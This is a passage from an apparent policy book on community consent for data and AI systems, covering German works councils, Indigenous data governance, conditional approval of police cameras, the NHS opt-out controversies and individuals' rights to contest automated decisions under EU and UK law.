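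If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop the system. If negotiations fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. The board has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, often a labour judge, whom the court appoints if the parties can't agree on one. The chair stays out of the first vote. If that vote is tied, the members discuss the matter further and vote again with the chair. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. Either side then has two weeks to ask a court to set it aside on the ground that the board went beyond its discretion.

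A works council can therefore make the employer wait, explain the system and negotiate over it, but it can't block the system forever. The employer pays for the board. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, so the employer can no longer dispute the need for one.

The best-known AI case shows a limit to the right. An employer published guidelines for ChatGPT and let its staff use it in a web browser through their own private accounts. The works council for the group of companies asked the Hamburg Labour Court to have the tool blocked, and the court refused in January 2024. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records and so could not use ChatGPT to monitor anyone. The two sides also already had an agreement about browsers. A company licence with a dashboard showing each employee's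 use would probably have needed the works council's consent.

The right covers only employees, and only where staff have elected a council, which is not the case at most small firms. German public offices have staff councils with similar powers. If a German city started scoring benefit claimants for fraud risk, the staff council could negotiate over whether managers may see how often each investigator overrides the score, but the claimants would gain nothing from this.

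### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent is the standard that Indigenous peoples apply to decisions about their lands, laws and, increasingly, data. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people, prior if it comes before the decision, and informed if they know what they are agreeing to. The people give or refuse consent through their own representative institutions, so a government cannot pick a few agreeable individuals and treat their approval as the people's consent.

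Governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about how far this amounts to a veto. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids relocating a people without its consent, but for new laws and for projects on Indigenous land it requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments take this to mean that they must try in good faith to get consent and may then go ahead without it. Indigenous organisations generally answer that a people that cannot refuse has only been consulted, and they are right on the ordinary meaning of "consent". But the declaration is not a treaty, so a people's power to refuse depends in practice on national law and on what the people itself controls.

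The declaration recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including genetic resources. It does not mention databases, but Indigenous organisations have built on that right. First Nations in Canada use principles called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is the practical one, because whoever holds the data can refuse to hand it over.

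The Navajo Nation, in the south-western United States, has its own research review board. Researchers need the board's permission to work with people on Navajo land, and must submit their manuscripts to it before publishing. Manuscript review would have helped the Havasupai, whose blood samples researchers used for studies the tribe had never heard of. In 2002 the Navajo Nation also imposed a moratorium on genetic research. The Nation's power comes from its authority over its territory, so it can't do much about a laboratory that recruits Navajo people outside that territory, in Phoenix for example, or already has samples.

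An agreement can also give a community this authority over data that someone else holds. In Ontario, the research institute ICES keeps health records for the whole province and can link them to a federal register of First Nations people. Under an agreement with the Chiefs of Ontario, which represents First Nations there, a First Nations committee reviews requests to use the linked data. This arrangement is practical for records that a government pooled long ago and can no longer realistically return.

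### Deadlock and silence

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens on deadlock | Whether silence means no |
|---|---|---|---|
| American surveillance ordinance | The elected council, usually after advice | The proposal fails if it lacks the votes | Yes for a new system, but often not for one already running |
| German works council | The employer and the employees' representatives together | A conciliation board with a neutral chair decides | Yes |
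| Free, prior and informed consent | The people's own institutions | The project should not go ahead, though national law may let the state override a refusal | Yes |

Of these bodies, an American city council is the least likely to consist of affected people. It answers to all voters, most of whom may never drive past the cameras. Employees choose their own works council, but the neutral chair can cast the deciding vote against it. An Indigenous institution that controls its own territory or data comes closest to having a complete veto.

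The legal effect of silence matters because busy councils and committees often fail to answer. German law treats silence differently depending on the decision. If an employer wants to hire somebody and the works council does not object within a week, the law counts its silence as consent. There is no such deadline for monitoring systems, so an employer who hears nothing has to keep asking or go to the conciliation board. In the United States, the ACLU's model bill bars the use of technology that the city council has not approved. Southerland found no equivalent ban in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley or San Francisco, so the police could keep using the tools they had while the reviews dragged on.

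### Approval with conditions

A council that can refuse a system can also set terms for it. In the camera city, a resolution might read:

> The police may use up to 200 cameras, only to find stolen cars and suspects in violent crimes. This approval ends in twelve months unless the council votes to renew it. Every three months, an auditor chosen by the council will check 300 searches picked at random. If more than three had no valid reason, or if any agency outside the state has gained access, the police must stop all searches within 24 hours. Searches may resume only after a council vote. If this approval ends, the city may leave the contract without a fee at 30 days' notice.

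The limit on purposes is of little use without the audit, because nobody outside the police would know about a breach. The size of the sample matters too. If 2 per cent of all searches are improper, a check of 300 will find more than three, and so exceed the 1 per cent limit, about 85 per cent of the time. A check of 100 would exceed the limit only 60 per cent of the time. If only one search in 200 is improper, the larger sample will still stop the system by chance about once in fifteen checks. That is tolerable if the council can meet quickly and look at the cases.

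An expiry date requires a system's supporters to win a majority to renew it, whereas a power to cancel requires its opponents to win a majority to end it. Nashville's council considered what Nashville Scene calls a "kill switch", which would have let members vote to end the Fusus contract at once. If the council's 40 members later split 20 to 20, the system would keep running under a kill switch but stop under an expiry date. A council that is unsure about a system should therefore prefer an expiry date.

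Renewal is harder to refuse once detectives rely on a system, because letting permission run out feels like a new decision to switch it off. In July 2026 Cleveland's council voted 9 to 6 to extend its contract with Flock for only six months and add privacy protections. Michael Polensek, who supported the extension, said that the city could not let its plate readers "go dark" (WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026)). It helps to decide in advance what evidence the council will want at renewal, such as the number of cases that officers could not have solved without the cameras.

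The contract has to match the approval. If the cameras cost $3,000 each a year and the supplier charges a year's payments for leaving early, the council would have to pay $600,000 to leave on the expiry date it set. A council can also approve conditions without having an executed contract, as happened in Oakland. According to Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License Plate Camera Network*, the council's conditions included a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a new call for bids within 18 months. But Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026) reported the following August that the city had still not executed the contract. Any condition that depends on the new contract does not bind the company until both sides sign.

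Either side can normally end a German works agreement at three months' notice, but on matters such as monitoring, its rules stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Employees keep their protections in the meantime, but the employer can also keep using the system, so this arrangement suits payroll software better than it would suit a camera network that half the city wants removed.

### Is a binding say worth the trouble?

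The main argument for giving communities a binding decision is that it changes what deployers propose. Nashville's mayor offered to ban facial recognition in the Fusus contract when he was short of votes, and Somerville's police withdrew two requests before they could be rejected. Sidewalk Labs gave up most of its 190 acres only when an agency with the power to refuse the plan insisted. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of places and mostly from people who follow these fights closely. Southerland, who wants to abolish police surveillance technology and thinks the ordinances are useful but weak, concedes that outsiders may never know whether police gave up a tool because of the law or for some other reason.

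Some opponents of surveillance object that the laws make matters worse, because a council vote lets the police answer later complaints by saying the community agreed. Seattle's run of approvals gives this objection some support. However, the city's ordinance also revealed that the transport department was tracking phones through their Wi-Fi signals, which at least one member of the working group had not known. And when records showed that a detective had used facial recognition without approval, campaigners could point to a rule, and they later won a ban across the county. Their argument would have been harder to win if no law had required the detective to get approval.

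Deployers complain more about delay. Seattle listed its police technologies in 2017 and had approved fewer than half of them four years later. The documents for one plate reader system ran to 353 pages. The delay did the police little harm, because they could keep using the tools. It mostly exhausted the reviewers, some of whom were unpaid. Delaying a new system hurts the deployer and anyone the system would have helped. Shorter documents would help both sides, and so would a deadline for the advisory body, as long as a missed deadline sends the proposal to a vote instead of counting as approval.

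Another objection is that organised people capture the process. In Seattle, an average of nine members of the public commented on each technology. The city's own review concluded that they were mainly white people from neighbourhoods where heavy surveillance was not a concern. Black residents were slightly over-represented in the published figures, at 11 per cent of commenters, but 11 per cent of nine people is one person. In Oakland, the speakers at the committee were overwhelmingly against Flock, but seven of eight councillors then voted for it. In Cleveland, members from the largely black East Side mostly supported the extension, while those from the West Side mostly opposed it. The views of people who attend council meetings may therefore differ from those of people in the most heavily policed neighbourhoods. This is a reason to reserve seats for those neighbourhoods on the advisory body,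 and for the council to seek out people who did not attend.

The most serious objection is that a refusal can deprive people of something they need. A veto in Allegheny County might have blocked a screening tool that researchers later credited with finding more children who needed help. Nashville's mayor said that losing Fusus would also take away tools that police were already using to send officers to residents. In Oakland, supporters of Flock argued that the cameras had to make up for a shortage of officers, and Local News Matters reports that the city had 509 officers when a study recommended at least 877. The shortage does not show that cameras are a good substitute. The privacy commission reviewed the police department's earlier uses of plate readers and found one in which the technology had been instrumental in solving a crime. It also found that officers made most of their searches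 within 48 hours of a camera recording the plate, although the department kept the records for two years.

A refusal is also easier to reverse than most deployers admit. Nashville's council changed course on private cameras within four months. The Navajo Nation began to reconsider its moratorium in 2017, when a cancer centre was about to open on its land and genetic testing had more to offer patients. Withdrawing a system already in use is usually harder. It therefore makes sense to treat a community's silence as a refusal when a system is new, but not when people already depend on it, as Kenyans do on their identity cards.

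## Checking whether a social licence exists and how it is lost

A council vote can decide whether a system may run, but the public may change its mind a year later, so a deployer has to keep checking that it still has a social licence. Since 2013, England's National Health Service (NHS) has announced three large schemes to make more use of patients' records, and all three have met organised opposition.

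### care.data, 2013 to 2016

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up a national Information Centre with the power to demand records from every family doctor (GP) in England. NHS England, which runs the health service, planned to use that power for a scheme called care.data. Every month the centre would extract coded information about referrals, prescriptions and other treatment, but not doctors' free-text notes. It would also collect each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex so that it could link their GP record to their hospital record. Five of the scheme's six official aims concerned care and the running of the service. The sixth was to promote economic growth by making England the default location for health services research.

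Early in 2014 NHS England sent every household a leaflet, *Better Information Means Better Care*. It explained the benefits but not the risks, although the Information Centre had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. It contained no opt-out form and mentioned the care.data scheme only when it directed readers to a website. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015) analysed the 201 comments left on the scheme's site. One person had received the leaflet together with a takeaway promotion and nearly threw both away. Another assumed that NHS England had deliberately made it look like junk mail.

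Patients could opt out through their GP only because the Health Secretary had promised they could. The Act gave them no right to opt out and overrode the main parts of data protection law, so the Information Commissioner, who enforces that law, had no power to enforce the promise.

Within weeks of the leaflet, NHS England suspended the scheme for six months. In May 2014 Parliament allowed data to be released only for health care, adult social care and the promotion of health, which seems to exclude life insurers but not drug companies. In June an official review described misuse of data by the Information Centre's predecessor. NHS England planned to restart the scheme in a few "pathfinder" areas, but closed it in 2016 after a review by the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health data. By then about 1.5 million people had opted out.

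### Why lawful use lacked a licence

Carter and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The first is that care.data lacked what they call warrants of trust, the cues people use to judge whether a project is safe and honest. Earlier research had found that people who join medical studies seldom absorb the information sheet's details but do notice whether the study looks properly run. The care.data leaflet resembled junk mail and left out the risks, which gave patients the wrong impression. The second reason is that patients expected their GP to keep their confidences, as GPs always had, and monthly data extraction broke with that expectation. The third is that patients could not tell whether the scheme served the public good, because its aims mixed better care with economic growth and nobody had made clear which companies would get the data.

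Carter and colleagues think that to have a social licence, a data programme must involve reciprocity, starting with two-way communication, must not exploit people, and must serve the public good. On this account, a fuller leaflet would not have saved care.data. Carter and colleagues point to Scotland, where researchers and officials linked health records under existing law, drew on public engagement, and chose safeguards according to the risks of each project.

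They wrote while the scheme was still paused and relied on earlier studies of why people take part in research. Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed 27 people in 2016 for *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*, including nine who had opted out of the scheme or campaigned against it. These nine were older, well-educated and recruited partly through a Twitter hashtag, so they cannot represent 1.5 million people. But their objections mostly fit the explanation. They supported research in principle but wanted a say in who used the records and who profited. One said they might opt back in once the organisers had got it right.

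Another interviewee thought care.data had merely exposed older practices. The NHS had been releasing hospital data for some 25 years, and people were furious when they found out. If that is right, the lack of public objection during those years was not evidence of a social licence.

### The 2021 GP data plan

On 12 May 2021 the government announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a central database of coded GP records in which codes would replace details that directly identified patients. Patients had until 23 June to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, used official data to show that 1,339,862 people registered a national data opt-out between the end of May and the end of June. This opt-out stops the NHS from using their confidential information for most research and planning. The share of registered patients who had opted out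 rose from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent. It more than doubled among people in their forties, and showed no clear relationship with how poor an area was. The organisers had already postponed the start once, and Kelly, in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*, reported that they planned to postpone it again.

| Date | What was happening | National opt-outs | Share of patients |
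|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | care.data was about to close | 1,228,832 | 2.2% |
| End of May 2021 | The government had just announced the GP data plan | 1,683,420 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | The first deadline had passed | 3,023,282 | 4.97% |
| 1 November 2021 | The plan was on hold | – | 5.39% |
| 31 May 2026 | MPs and campaigners were disputing Palantir's contract | – | 5.62% |

Many of the people who rushed to opt out probably chose the wrong form. Besides the national opt-out, England has one that patients give to their GP, which stops their record from leaving the surgery. According to *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a timeline by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, the GP opt-out was the one that mattered for GP data, but NHS England clearly signposted only the national one. The GP opt-out rate rose by about a quarter, from 2.59 to 3.3 per cent, while the national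 rate roughly doubled.

Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much harm opt-outs do. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of ten million adults with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. If 5 per cent of people opted out at random, that chance would fall to 78 per cent, and if 20 per cent did, it would fall to 71 per cent. They worry more that people who opt out may differ from those who stay, which could create false links between illnesses. Nobody can measure that effect because the data is missing. medConfidential replies that the damage is always hypothetical and that projects which looked for it have not published any evidence of it. Both can be right at an opt-out rate of 5 per cent, but the figures give more cause for concern about much higher rates.

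### The Federated Data Platform

The third scheme, the NHS Federated Data Platform, has a different design. It connects records that hospitals and other bodies hold in separate systems, so staff can, for example, match a patient on the waiting list to a free operating theatre. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each hospital trust controls its own version and removes names and NHS numbers before sharing data nationally. In November 2023 NHS England gave the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group led by Palantir, an American company known for its work for armies and police forces.

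As early as August 2023, the National Data Guardian's *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) acknowledged public concern about the programme and advised the NHS on how to address it. In July 2026 the NHS gave its critics a new complaint when it admitted that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, 2026). The same month, the House of Commons health committee wrote of "serious mistrust" of Palantir and urged the government to leave the contract at its first break point (Health Tech World, *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, 2026).

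The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* reports the figures that James Frith, by then the health innovation minister, gave in his August reply. About 20,000 people had opted out when the NHS announced the platform in 2023, and another 60,000 did so in the four months before his reply. Frith attributed the recent rise to media interest, but worried that mistrust of Palantir would stop people sharing data. For comparison, he wrote that the 2021 plan had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 per cent to above 5. The official rate before that plan was 2.77 per cent, so his comparison exaggerates the 2021 rise and makes the recent one look smaller.

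People who opted out over Palantir may have achieved less than they hoped. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer from April that the national data opt-out did not then apply to the platform. A patient who opted out that summer therefore stayed on the Palantir system and instead withdrew their data from medical researchers who had nothing to do with the contract.

On 16 November 2026 Frith announced that the contract would run for two more years, until March 2029. The search for a successor will start in the second half of 2027. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", but did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Campaigners disagreed about the outcome. Good Law Project (2026), in *WIN*, treats the end date as a victory, whereas Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP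 contract to end in 2029*, objects that ministers could have told Palantir to leave and chose not to.

It is unclear how much the lack of a social licence influenced the decision. In October the National Data Guardian had advised Frith to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" in choosing suppliers (National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026)). But Frith's stated reason was over-dependence on a single technology, which would be a concern even with a well-liked supplier. The Guardian also strongly supported the platform's aims, and NHS England and Palantir maintain that the platform is already improving services. People may well accept connected records but reject the company that connects them, so a deployer that asks a single question about "the platform" will not learn which of the two has lost its licence.

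### A model from mining

The best-known way of measuring social licence comes from the extractive industry, which made the term popular. Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang, of Australia's national science agency, developed it in *The Paths to Social Licence to Operate* (2014). They surveyed people in an Australian region with an extractive industry twice, asking whether the company had treated residents fairly when making decisions, how pleasant residents' contact with its staff had been, and how the industry had affected local services. They also asked how far people trusted the company and whether they accepted what it was doing.

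Moffat and Zhang found that fair procedure and good contact predicted trust, and that trust predicted acceptance. Their method, path analysis, estimates the strength of each link, in roughly this form:

- trust = a × fairness + b × quality of contact + c × effects on the area
- acceptance = d × trust

Suppose that a is 0.4 and d is 0.6 (invented figures), with every answer measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. Other things being equal, residents who rate the procedure one standard deviation fairer would trust the company 0.4 standard deviations more and accept it 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 standard deviations more. A company could compare that with b × d, the corresponding figure for contact, to decide whether to change how it makes decisions or how its staff behave.

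The model is not proof that fairness causes acceptance. Someone whose brother works at the mine may find the company both fair and acceptable for that reason alone. Asking people twice helps show which attitude changed first, but it does not remove such influences.

Fair procedure is the easiest measure to apply to data systems. A city can ask drivers whether the police listened to people like them before putting up cameras, and whether anyone explained the decision. Procedure was also a problem for care.data, whose opponents often supported research but resented how the NHS had handled the scheme. Contact is harder to apply because hardly anyone meets the staff of a data centre. Patients meet their GP and benefit claimants meet a clerk, so a survey has to ask about GPs and clerks, who may dislike the system themselves.

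Data systems are also harder to notice than mines. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults, only half knew that the NHS worked with technology companies. Someone who has never heard of a system cannot say whether its owner treated them fairly. A survey should therefore ask about awareness first and report separately on people who already knew about the system. It should also include enough people from the most exposed groups, such as the congregation at the mosque, to report their answers separately.

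### What each signal can get wrong

Most deployers will not run a path analysis. They will look at whatever signs they have, and each of these invites a different mistake.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | How common a view is | People predict their own behaviour badly |
| Opt-outs | How many people objected enough to act | Few may know about the choice, or it may be hard to use |
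| Complaints | What people object to, and why | The number depends on whether somebody organises them |
| Refusals by staff | Problems that the public cannot see | Staff may be speaking for themselves |

The most common mistake is to read a low opt-out rate as approval, when many people do not know they can opt out. At the end of May 2026 the rate was 5.62 per cent. In the survey that month, 36 per cent of people did not know they could opt out and 21 per cent were unsure, which leaves 43 per cent who knew. If everyone who opted out belonged to that group, about 13 per cent of those who knew they had a choice had opted out. This figure is rough, because it combines a survey of British adults with a count of English patients of all ages, but it is more than double the official rate.

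Opting out also takes a lot of work. A parent who wants both opt-outs for the whole family has to give the GP a paper form, have each person over 13 register online, and post another form for the younger children. In 2014, a single form covered everybody.

Polls err in the other direction. In July 2023, Foxglove's *Almost half of adults will opt out of sharing health data* (2023) reported that almost half of adults would opt out if Palantir won the contract. Palantir won it, and about 20,000 people opted out, or roughly one patient in 3,000. Foxglove was campaigning against the company, but its question explains only part of the gap. Telling an interviewer that you would opt out is easier than doing it, and many people presumably never heard who had won.

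Some people may also have believed that they had already opted out. In the 2026 survey, 27 per cent thought they had, nearly five times the official opt-out rate, which suggests that about four in five of them were wrong. Understanding Patient Data found that this group was more confident than average in the NHS's data security, and concluded that opting out reflects "informed caution" more than resistance. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the group had probably not opted out and may have felt confident because they wrongly believed that their records were protected.

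Official counts also need careful reading. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* gives 3,619,104 opt-outs for November 2024 and a rate of 5.40 per cent. Together these figures imply 67 million registered patients, but England had about 62 million. According to the same page, an opt-out stays on record after the patient dies, so the count probably includes dead patients whom the rate excludes.

Complaints contain more information than opt-outs, because people give reasons. In September 2026, 44,000 people lodged legal objections to the Palantir platform (Stanciuc 2026, in *Palantir NHS data platform*). That is fewer than one patient in a thousand, and the total partly reflects how many people the campaign reached. The objections still matter, because most people need some help to discover that they can object. A deployer can learn more from reading a few hundred of them and checking whether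 the reasons are true than from the total.

Staff are often the first to see that a data scheme is losing public support. In the summer of 2014 the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, voted for care.data to ask patients to opt in. A survey of more than 400 GPs for the magazine *Pulse* then found that 31 per cent intended to opt their patients out if NHS England refused, although this would have been unlawful. One GP described patients who liked the idea until they learned that people outside medicine could see their records and that drug companies could use them. This was better evidence of informed opinion than any count of leaflets delivered. However, a GP who opts out a whole surgery without asking has decided for the patients, just as NHS England had. Blanket opt-outs can also distort the figures. medConfidential found that fewer than ten practices, out of several thousand,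 accounted for a tenth of all GP opt-outs in England, for reasons that remain unclear.

A deployer should therefore compare signals that are unreliable for different reasons. In the camera city, a low number of complaints would mean little on its own. It would mean more if a survey found that most drivers knew about the cameras and how to complain, and if officers were willing to use the system as the policy describes. A change in a signal is usually more informative than its level. The NHS could learn very little from the English opt-out rate while it barely moved for four years after 2021, but a minister could tell from an extra 60,000 opt-outs in four months that something had gone wrong.

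### Who grants the licence?

Critics of social licence complain that nobody can say who issues it. Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021), in *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, searched the biomedical literature and found nine publications that described the idea. All nine named the party that receives the licence, but only three specified who grants it, as "publics", "communities" or "stakeholders". None of the nine definitions explains how the licence could be withdrawn. Muller and colleagues support the concept but concede that its requirements "remain vague".

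A company can easily claim a social licence when the term is vaguely defined. The definition that Muller and colleagues propose does not prevent this, because it requires researchers' activities to be trustworthy but treats "trustworthy" as meaning that people trust them. A company could meet that standard through good advertising without deserving to. They also suggest that researchers may assume they have a licence where their good conduct has produced a positive public attitude, and that voluntary codes reduce the need for more rules. Both suggestions would also suit a mining company, or a developer whose planned data centre has angered the neighbours.

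Social licence is arguably more useful for finding out that acceptance is missing than for certifying that it exists. No one could have said when the public licensed the NHS to release hospital data, but by February 2014 care.data plainly had no licence. The term describes a problem that a legal review would have missed. Carter and colleagues also look beyond how many people approve, and ask whether reasonable citizens could at least see the result, and the way the deployer reached it, as defensible. People will disagree about that too, but a company cannot settle the question by announcing that it is popular.

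Other supporters want to put the licence in writing. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025), produced with the French development agency, proposes social licensing for the re-use of data from low- and middle-income countries. A community first answers a questionnaire about which uses it would accept. Lawyers then turn the answers into clauses in the agreement that gives an outside organisation access to the data. Options for the last stage, enforcement, include contract law, national regulation, community oversight, and trusts or cooperatives that manage data on people's behalf.

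Suppose 40 village clinics pool their records and a university wants to use them to predict malaria outbreaks. The villages' health committees might agree on condition that the university does not sell the data, reports its findings to them every six months, and asks again before using the records for anything else. If the university breaks a condition, the committees can end its access with 14 days' notice. Anyone can then see who granted the licence, what it covers and how the committees can withdraw it.

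Like other forms of community consent, such an agreement raises the problem of who may speak for the group. If a woman avoids her village's health committee because her husband's family runs it, the committee's signature is weak evidence that she agrees. A signature also does not guarantee lasting acceptance. The GovLab has worked out the questionnaire and the clauses more fully than the enforcement, where a village is likely to be weakest. Few health committees can afford to sue a foreign university, so it would help if the ministry or the funder had a duty to act for them. Committees also need a clause covering copies of the data and models the university has already trained, because closing its access to the database does not delete either.

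## How one person can challenge a decision

A fraud score can be wrong about one resident even if the city accepts it as a whole. Suppose the council writes to Ruth, who claims housing benefit, to say that "following a review" it has stopped her payments and wants £1,800 back. To put this right, she first has to learn that a computer score led to the review. She needs the reasons for the score, and then evidence that it was mistaken. Someone with the power to reverse the decision has to consider that evidence, restart her payments and cancel the debt. The council should also fix the fault so that the next claimant in her position doesn't get the same letter. A challenge can fail at any of these steps.

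### What the law gives at each step

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to face a decision that a computer makes on its own if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A deployer may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and agreement cases, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards.

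Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules apply to decisions made with no "meaningful human involvement". A British deployer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such decisions, unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. People's rights after a decision are much as before. The deployer must still tell them about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

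The United States has no general law of this kind, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers some decisions that rely on reports about people, such as a landlord's rejection of a tenant because of a screening agency's report.

| Step | EU and UK data protection law | US law on tenant screening |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system was used | The deployer must disclose fully automated decisions | The landlord must say that a report counted against the tenant, and name the agency |
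| Getting reasons | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", on request | The main factors, if the landlord used a credit score |
| Getting evidence | A copy of the person's own data | A free copy of the file, which need not include risk scores |
| Review | A human at the deployer, if the decision was fully automated | The agency must recheck disputed facts, normally within 30 days |
| Remedy | Corrected data, and compensation for damage | A corrected file, but the landlord need not reconsider |
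| Correction for others | No express duty to look for similar cases | No express duty to look for similar cases |

The American rules are better than the European ones at the first step, because the landlord has to send the notice even if a human made the decision. But their remedy is weak, because a tenant may get the agency to delete somebody else's criminal record from her file and still lose the flat, which has been let to another family by then.

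### When a score counts as a decision

The European rights in the table mostly depend on the decision being fully automated, which gives deployers a reason to say that a human made it. The EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation of her score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

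Ruth's council both calculates the score and acts on it, so her rights depend on what its officer does between those two steps. An officer who confirms 99 flags out of 100 after a minute's glance adds very little. If the officer reads each file and drops a third of the flags, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Ruth can't tell from her letter how closely the officer checked, but the council should be able to show her how often its officers overrule the score. She should also check for an ordinary right of appeal, which many benefit decisions carry whether or not a computer was involved. The deadline is often about a month.

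Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify data law. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first draft appeared to leave those changes out. The member states settled their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two agree, the existing article applies.

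### Getting reasons

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The agency refused to explain the assessment, claiming trade secrets. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides what she may see.

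*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, stresses that under that ruling an explanation must be detailed enough for the person to use her other rights, including the right to contest. BEUC is campaigning for stronger rights, but here it is reporting the court's own reasoning. An explanation such as "Our system found an elevated risk" would therefore not be enough, because nobody could base an objection on it.

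The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that could help when a human made the decision with a computer's help. *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, but not to those listed under critical infrastructure.

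It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86. But it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. A deployer can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before then, so it does not yet have to explain its decisions. A claimant can answer that the Annex III list already exists and that lawmakers postponed three sections by name but not Article 86.

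The claimant has the stronger argument. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but a council should not need a technical standard to tell Ruth why it stopped her payments. Until a court settles the matter, though, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. The delay has also postponed the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, so for now, even on the generous reading, a person may have a right to an explanation without being told that such a system was used.

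Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean mainly cases that the GDPR's right to explanation does not cover. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision. Someone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint one.

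### What an explanation cannot show

Suppose the council fully explains to Ruth that her score was high because £600 a month of undeclared income reached her bank account. This may accurately describe how the score arose, but the £600 was her lodger's rent, which she had declared on another form, and the system counted it twice. Ruth can learn from the explanation how the computer used the facts on file, but she needs to show that those facts were wrong.

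Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, centres a theory of failed challenges on the distinction between explaining a decision and contesting it. When an organisation explains a decision, it tells the person what it chooses to include and treats the decision as settled. To contest the decision, the person must be able to direct the inquiry and check what she has been told. Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on unexplained decisions and neglected four other failures: a person may get reasons but no evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, have an appeal without clear standards, or win an appeal that changes nothing.

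A more formal treatment comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They compare the decision a person received with two others that she might have received. For the fraud score, the three are:

- the decision that matches the truth: flag the claimant if y = 1, meaning that the council really overpaid her
- the decision that her true circumstances warrant: flag her if p(x) > τ
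- the actual decision: flag her if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts about her and x̃ for the facts on file. The true probability of an overpayment among people with her facts is p, which the model estimates as p̂. The council chooses the threshold τ. A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the first line and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second.

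All 750 claimants whom the score wrongly picked could contest its decision in the first sense. Many could not contest it in the second sense, because people in their circumstances do have a higher rate of overpayments, and the council accepted some false alarms when it set the threshold. Ruth can contest it in both senses. The system scored her at 0.31, above the threshold of 0.20, but would have scored her at 0.12 if it had counted the lodger's rent only once. Claimants can use these definitions in a negotiation to hold the council to its own standards, but not to argue that the threshold itself is unfair.

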